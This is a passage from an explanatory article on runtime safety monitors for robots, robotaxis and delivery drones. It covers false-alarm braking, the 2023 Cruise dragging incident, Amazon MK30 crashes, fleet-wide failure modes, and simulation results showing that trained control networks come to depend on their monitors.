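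The designer still has to choose the bound, and Agrawal and Panagou estimated theirs from data recorded while the drone hovered. Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a bound measured at hover may be too small for fast flight. It also doesn't account for outdoor wind.

A monitor can keep testing the model by comparing where the robot went with where the model predicted it would go. Once the prediction exists, this takes one subtraction per state variable. If the difference exceeds the bound, the robot can slow down while it still has room to stop. But gentle driving won't reveal brakes that have become too weak for an emergency stop. Operators have to test the brakes separately, for example with a hard stop before each shift.

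The model also has to cover other people and vehicles. In the tests by Musau and colleagues, the monitor predicted the positions of other cars by holding their speed and direction constant for one second. If a car moving at 1.5 m/s stopped suddenly, it could be up to 1.5 metres from its predicted position. Allowing for every possible maneuver would avoid this error but make the monitor more conservative.

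### When needless interventions cause harm

A robot that brakes unnecessarily can cause an accident. In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, after two motorcyclists were hurt when they hit the backs of its braking vehicles. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA closed the investigation after a software update, noting that the earlier software may have "reacted over-cautiously" and wrongly anticipated collisions. It doesn't say that a separate monitor triggered the braking.

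Hard braking isn't always a safe fallback. For example, a car and a motorcycle 15 metres behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s. The motorcyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the motorcycle needs about 34 metres to stop. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 metres, so the motorcycle has only 29 metres and hits the car. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², the motorcycle has 37.5 metres and stops in time. A monitor that starts slowing the car gently and saves hard braking for confirmed danger would cause fewer crashes of this kind.

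Needless braking also tempts developers to switch the protection off. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators reported that Uber kept emergency braking off while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behavior, and relied on the person behind the wheel to intervene. Just over a second before the impact, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the car didn't.

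Uber's concern about erratic braking was reasonable, but its backup was a person who had to notice the danger without help from the disabled system. It is safer to treat any change to a monitor's threshold as a change to the safety design, and to repeat the tests for both missed failures and false alarms. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to intervene, which makes pilots less tempted to disable it.

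### A fallback that makes things worse

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Much of the public detail comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, not from an official investigation. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote one, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It deals mainly with how the company treated officials and does not assess the safety of the vehicles. The other, by the engineering firm Exponent, examines the technical cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two into a timeline and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favorably as possible.

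| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's computer orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a mode that brings the taxi to a halt |
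| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest |

Exponent found that the taxi could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It also found that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) explains that this mistake led the taxi to pull over. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

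The taxi tried to reach a "minimal risk condition", much like the Unitree humanoid's minimum-risk condition, by pulling over. This would clear the lane after a minor side impact, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and it was already moving when remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact.

Koopman recommends that after a collision the vehicle wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars pull over so quickly, but this is his conjecture, not a finding of either report.

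A simple check for wheel slip limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's movement, which made one of the front wheels spin, and the taxi stopped in response. Without that response, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Detecting wheel slip doesn't require recognizing a person, so a small monitor can do it even when a large vision system has failed. But the taxi still took about seven seconds to stop after it began to pull over.

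Amazon's drones have a fallback called a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches to vertical flight and looks for a clear place to land. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of this fallback on an MK30 drone that February. The team had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the crash to a failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

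The same fallback worked in Texas that November. FLYING reports that an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery and then made a contingent landing, with damaged propellers but no injuries.

Both the taxi and the drone in the February test moved again after a collision had stopped them. A robot's estimate of its surroundings is least reliable right after a collision, because something may be under it or too close for its sensors to detect. If a machine can safely stay still, a sensible default is for it to wait until a person clears it to move, as Nesti and colleagues required of their rover after an emergency stop.

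### One cause, many robots

If robots fail independently, an operator can deal with them one at a time. For example, if each of 200 taxis stops for five minutes once every 100 hours, an average of only about 0.17 are stopped at any moment. But if the taxis also stop when they lose the mobile network, one outage can halt all 200 and block the roads that emergency vehicles need. Koopman mentions mass strandings of robotaxis and cites an August 2023 news report about a long line of stationary Cruise cars in San Francisco.

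Drones that return to the same base have a similar problem. If 20 arrive together and each occupies the only landing pad for 30 seconds, the last waits nine and a half minutes. A battery reserve that is enough for a drone landing alone may be too small for the last one in the queue. Operators can spread returning drones across several sites, or set each reserve for the longest likely queue. They can also test the fallback on the whole fleet at once, at least in simulation.

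Robots with the same software and maps can also miss the same hazard. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the agency's public records, reproduces the factual report:

- At about 6:58 a.m., Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops and found no obstruction. The crew normally scanned twice a day, with the next scan around midday.
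- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up the crane, which reached an estimated 197 feet. The drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet.
- At 9:49, the crane operator felt a drone hit the crane.
- At 9:56, the other drone left the base. It struck the crane about two minutes later.

The factual report doesn't determine a cause. The other drone took off about seven minutes after the first collision, so a rule that stopped all launches whenever the base lost contact with a drone might have prevented that launch. The rule needs almost no computing power, but it has to run at the base because a drone's own sensors can't detect that another drone has crashed.

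Software updates create the same risk, as the two Oregon crashes four minutes apart suggest. An operator can limit it by installing an update on one robot and checking the results before installing it on the others.

### A network that depends on its monitor

Training a network with a monitor protects the robot from the network's early mistakes, but it can also prevent the network from learning to avoid them. Suppose the network commands full thrust towards an obstacle, and the fallback keeps the robot safe by braking instead. If the training program records the good result with the network's original command, the network learns to command full thrust in that situation.

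Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this in simulation in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 networks, ten with different random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, training method and monitor. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They then tested each network 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

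The table shows results for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a monitor that simulates the fallback before allowing a command. In some training runs, the network lost points each time the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
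| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Without penalties, removing the monitor cut the success rate in 2D docking from 92% to 34%. Penalties reduced this dependence on the monitor but didn't remove it. The dependence also varied between networks trained the same way with different seeds, so an engineer can't assume that a training method is safe because one network passed.

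The type of monitor made a difference too. When Hamilton and colleagues used a safe region defined in advance, networks trained with penalties docked in 2D 88% of the time with the monitor and 89% without it. Networks trained without penalties docked 85% of the time with the monitor and 83% without it, but without it they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps in an average run, compared with about 1 of 703 for the networks trained with penalties. The success rate counted only docking, so it made the networks trained without penalties look independent of the monitor too.

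PPO training worked badly when the fallback's command was recorded as if the network had chosen it. On the pendulum, networks trained this way needed about 28 interventions in each 200-step run, and without the monitor they lasted only 65 steps on average. In 2D docking with the predefined region, they never docked.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a monitor, but with penalties for violations, gave the most consistent results. Where training has to be safe throughout, they recommend using a monitor with penalties. They tested only in simulation and gave the network the exact state, so their results don't show how often a network would come to depend on the monitor on a real robot.

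Some later work treats a controller's dependence on its monitor as useful. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a network chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so that it communicates less often. With the monitor and its penalties removed, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds on a cartpole and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds on a quadrotor, and both strayed further from their targets. *Learning When to Act* argues that the network can take advantage of the safety the monitor provides. This design is reasonable if the monitor is always available and works nearly every time.

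A network that comes to rely on its monitor can issue dangerous commands more often, so more of them get through when the monitor fails to catch them. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the network issues such a command once every 100 hours, one gets through every 100,000 hours on average. If it issues one every minute, one gets through about every 17 hours. Developers could detect this reliance before the robot is used by testing the network in simulation with the monitor switched off and counting violations as well as completed tasks.
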